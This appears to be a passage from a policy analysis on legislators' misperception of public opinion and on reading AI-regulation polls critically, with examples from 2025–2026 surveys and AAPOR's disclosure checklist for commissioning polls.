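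Politicians in both parties overestimated support for conservative positions, Republicans more than Democrats. The error was over 20 percentage points on gun control. Republican politicians in districts where most people favoured same-sex marriage thought, on average, that their constituents opposed it by three to one. Politicians could generally tell which districts were more conservative than others, but they overestimated conservatism nearly everywhere.

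One likely cause is that politicians hear from an unrepresentative group. In 2008 Republican citizens were 39% more likely than Democrats to report having contacted their member of the House, especially if that member was also a Republican. The error could therefore change direction if a different group became more active. On AI, technology companies and safety campaigners probably contact legislators far more than the average voter.

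*Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2019) found that senior congressional staff also misjudged constituents' opinions. Those who relied more on conservative and business groups for information had more distorted views, and staff tended to assume that constituents agreed with them. Newer research discussed in the Niskanen Center's *Elites Misperceive the Public* found the same assumption but less support for a general conservative bias.

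*Understanding and Reducing Biases in Elite Beliefs About the Electorate* reports an experiment that encouraged officials not to project their own views onto voters. This made them less likely to overestimate support for policies they favoured, but no better at identifying which side had a majority.

Nobody seems to have tested how accurately legislators judge public opinion on AI policy. Their staff judged quite well how highly voters rank AI as an issue. Few of those surveyed by Punchbowl News expected it to be among voters' top issues, and few voters put it there. Staff may be worse at judging which AI policies voters want. In HillFaith's *Most Congressional Aides Want Fed/State Mix of AI Regs*, 37% of congressional aides wanted only federal regulation of AI, while 16% of voters told the AI Policy Institute that they would bar states from regulating it. The two surveys asked different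 questions, but aides who assume that voters share their views could easily overestimate support for blocking state laws.

Public consultations aren't a good substitute for polls, because people choose whether to take part, so the responses mostly show what interested people think. *Lost in Translation* (Moreno and Aaronson, 2025) compared consultations on AI in the United States, Australia and Colombia. Fewer than 1% of citizens took part, according to George Washington University's *New Study Shows Public Feedback On AI Is Highly Overlooked By Policymakers* (2025). The low share matters less than the self-selection, since a good national poll interviews far less than 1% of the population. Consultations can still turn up objections and technical details that no pollster thought to ask about.

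In testimony to a House committee, Neblo (2025) drew on 19 years of experiments with deliberative town halls to recommend better ways for members of Congress to hear from constituents. Those meetings can show a legislator how people reason about a bill. But even a mediocre poll is usually a better guide to how many people support it than a legislator's impression, because the poll's faults are known.

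### How people used AI polls in 2025 and 2026

Sanders has relied on polls more openly than most officials. In the *Wall Street Journal* article *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, Sanders cited Quinnipiac's findings that 74% of Americans thought the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI and that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good. These figures support the general claim that Congress should do more. They don't support a particular bill, and neither is about AI threatening "maybe the human race", as the subtitle puts it. Sanders also wrote, accurately, that only 5% thought AI's developers represented their interests, but 46% had told Quinnipiac that they didn't know enough to say.

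BeInCrypto's *97% of Americans Want AI Regulated* reports that Sanders cited an even larger figure in May 2026, when he told Congress that 97% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety. A group that large must include many people who disagree about what the rules should be. Sanders was also promoting a moratorium on new data centres at the time, which some Democrats called "idiocy". The 97% figure is strong evidence that Americans want some rules, but it is very little help in judging whether they support a moratorium.

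AI companies cite polls too. Anthropic sponsored the Massachusetts survey of 1,264 registered voters while state legislators were considering a bill that would make the largest AI companies assess catastrophic risks, publish safety plans and report serious incidents. MassINC Polling Group's one-page summary, *Massachusetts voters support state oversight of powerful AI models* (2026), reported that 75% supported the package and 13% opposed it.

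MassINC followed good polling practice by drawing its sample from the state's voter file, publishing every question, naming the sponsor and including the design effect in its margin of error. But the question on the bill gave no argument against it and came after several questions about the dangers of unregulated AI. The summary was also selective. It reported that 81% of voters had heard at least a fair amount about AI, but not that 81% had heard little or nothing about the state's efforts to regulate it.

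Legislators could fairly conclude from the poll that voters liked the bill's main requirements when they read them, but not that voters had been demanding the bill or would still support it after a campaign against it. The poll is also weak evidence on loss of control, because its examples of catastrophic risk were weapons, cyberattacks and other events with mass casualties or huge damage, which people could cause by misusing AI.

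Campaigners' polls on state AI laws show how much a question's premise matters. In 2025 Congress considered a budget bill provision that would have banned states from enforcing AI laws. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* found that Republican voters opposed the ban by 50% to 31%. When the question gave protecting children as a reason not to block state laws, 68% of Republicans agreed that they should not be blocked. The 50% to 31% result is better evidence of opposition to the ban, because the 68% result mainly shows that child safety is a persuasive argument. The 68% result also has little to do with AI takeover.

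A year later, The Tech Oversight Project's *Obernolte and Trahan’s Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026) cited polls in two districts to argue against a bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. The bill would stop states from regulating the development of AI models. The group reported that 56% of likely voters in Obernolte's district and 63% in Trahan's opposed weakening existing laws on catastrophic risk. If the poll questions also used the word "weaken", they contained an assumption that the bill's supporters would dispute, since supporters could describe the bill as replacing many state laws with one national standard.

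National polling suggests that this would matter. Half of the AI Policy Institute's respondents wanted states to regulate AI until Congress passes its own law, so they might accept a federal law that replaced state laws. The threat to the two politicians was also weaker than the headline suggested. In Obernolte's district, 43% said they would be less likely to support a candidate who backed weakening the laws, so at least 13% of voters opposed the policy but wouldn't hold it against a candidate. The question also asked about that issue alone.

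In all of these cases, the polls were better evidence of a general preference for rules than of support for the particular measure at stake. That preference is also less partisan than usual. In Demand Progress' poll, Democrats and Republicans were no more than 9 points apart on whether they worried more about too much or too little regulation of AI, but at least 34 points apart when asked the same question about business in general.

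### What to request when commissioning a poll

A 2024 poll on SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, is a good model. Opponents had criticised earlier polls by the AI Policy Institute, which supported the bill, so the institute wrote a new questionnaire with Dean Ball, a researcher sceptical of AI regulation. The institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* gives the full text of the main question, which described the bill's requirements and the case on each side. Voters supported the bill by 62% to 25%.

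The supporters' lead shrank in later questions. When respondents read more arguments, 54% agreed with the supporters and 28% with the opponents. When they saw which public figures were on each side, the split was 48% to 33%. The questions differed, so the smaller lead doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind, but a legislator learns more from all three results than from the first alone. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill two weeks after the poll.

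An adviser commissioning a poll on loss of control should ask the pollster to:

- have a supporter and an opponent of the bill agree on the wording before anyone sees results
- use the bill's own definitions, in plain language
- offer the bill's real rivals, including existing law, along with "don't know"
- name a specific cost to a random half of the sample
- ask an open question about priorities before mentioning AI
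- interview the same people again a few months later
- publish every question, including those with unwelcome results.

The contract should also require disclosure. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the professional body for US pollsters, amended *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) in June 2026. The code now lists 12 items that pollsters should disclose as soon as they release results. AAPOR's *Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026) sets out the same items separately.

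| Item to disclose | What to look for in a poll on AI |
|---|---|
| 1. Data collection strategy | Whether it was a survey, a focus group or interviews by an AI program |
| 2. Sponsor and pollster | The original source of the money, if it differs from the sponsor |
| 3. Questionnaire | Exact wording, and anything respondents read beforehand |
| 4. Population | Adults, registered voters or likely voters |
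| 5. Sampling and recruitment | Probability sample, opt-in panel or AI-generated answers, and any payment |
| 6. Mode and language | Telephone, text message or web |
| 7. Dates | Whether an AI incident had just been in the news |
| 8. Sample size and precision | Whether the margin of error includes the design effect |
| 9. Weighting | Which traits the pollster adjusted for, and the source of the targets |
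| 10. Data quality | Checks for careless, false and automated respondents |
| 11. Limitations | A statement of errors that the margin doesn't cover |
| 12. Use of AI | What it did, and how people checked its work |

Two AAPOR rules are especially relevant to online polls. Pollsters shouldn't call AI-generated answers a "poll" or "survey", and they shouldn't publish a margin of error for an opt-in sample unless they explain the statistical model behind it and how they checked its assumptions.

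MassINC's topline covers most of the 12 items on AAPOR's disclosure list but doesn't describe any checks for false respondents, and AAPOR wants pollsters to say so if they made none. An adviser can also ask for details such as response rates and the number of people in each subgroup, which AAPOR expects pollsters to provide within 30 days of a request. But AAPOR doesn't certify pollsters' competence, and a pollster could disclose all 12 items and still ask a badly slanted question.
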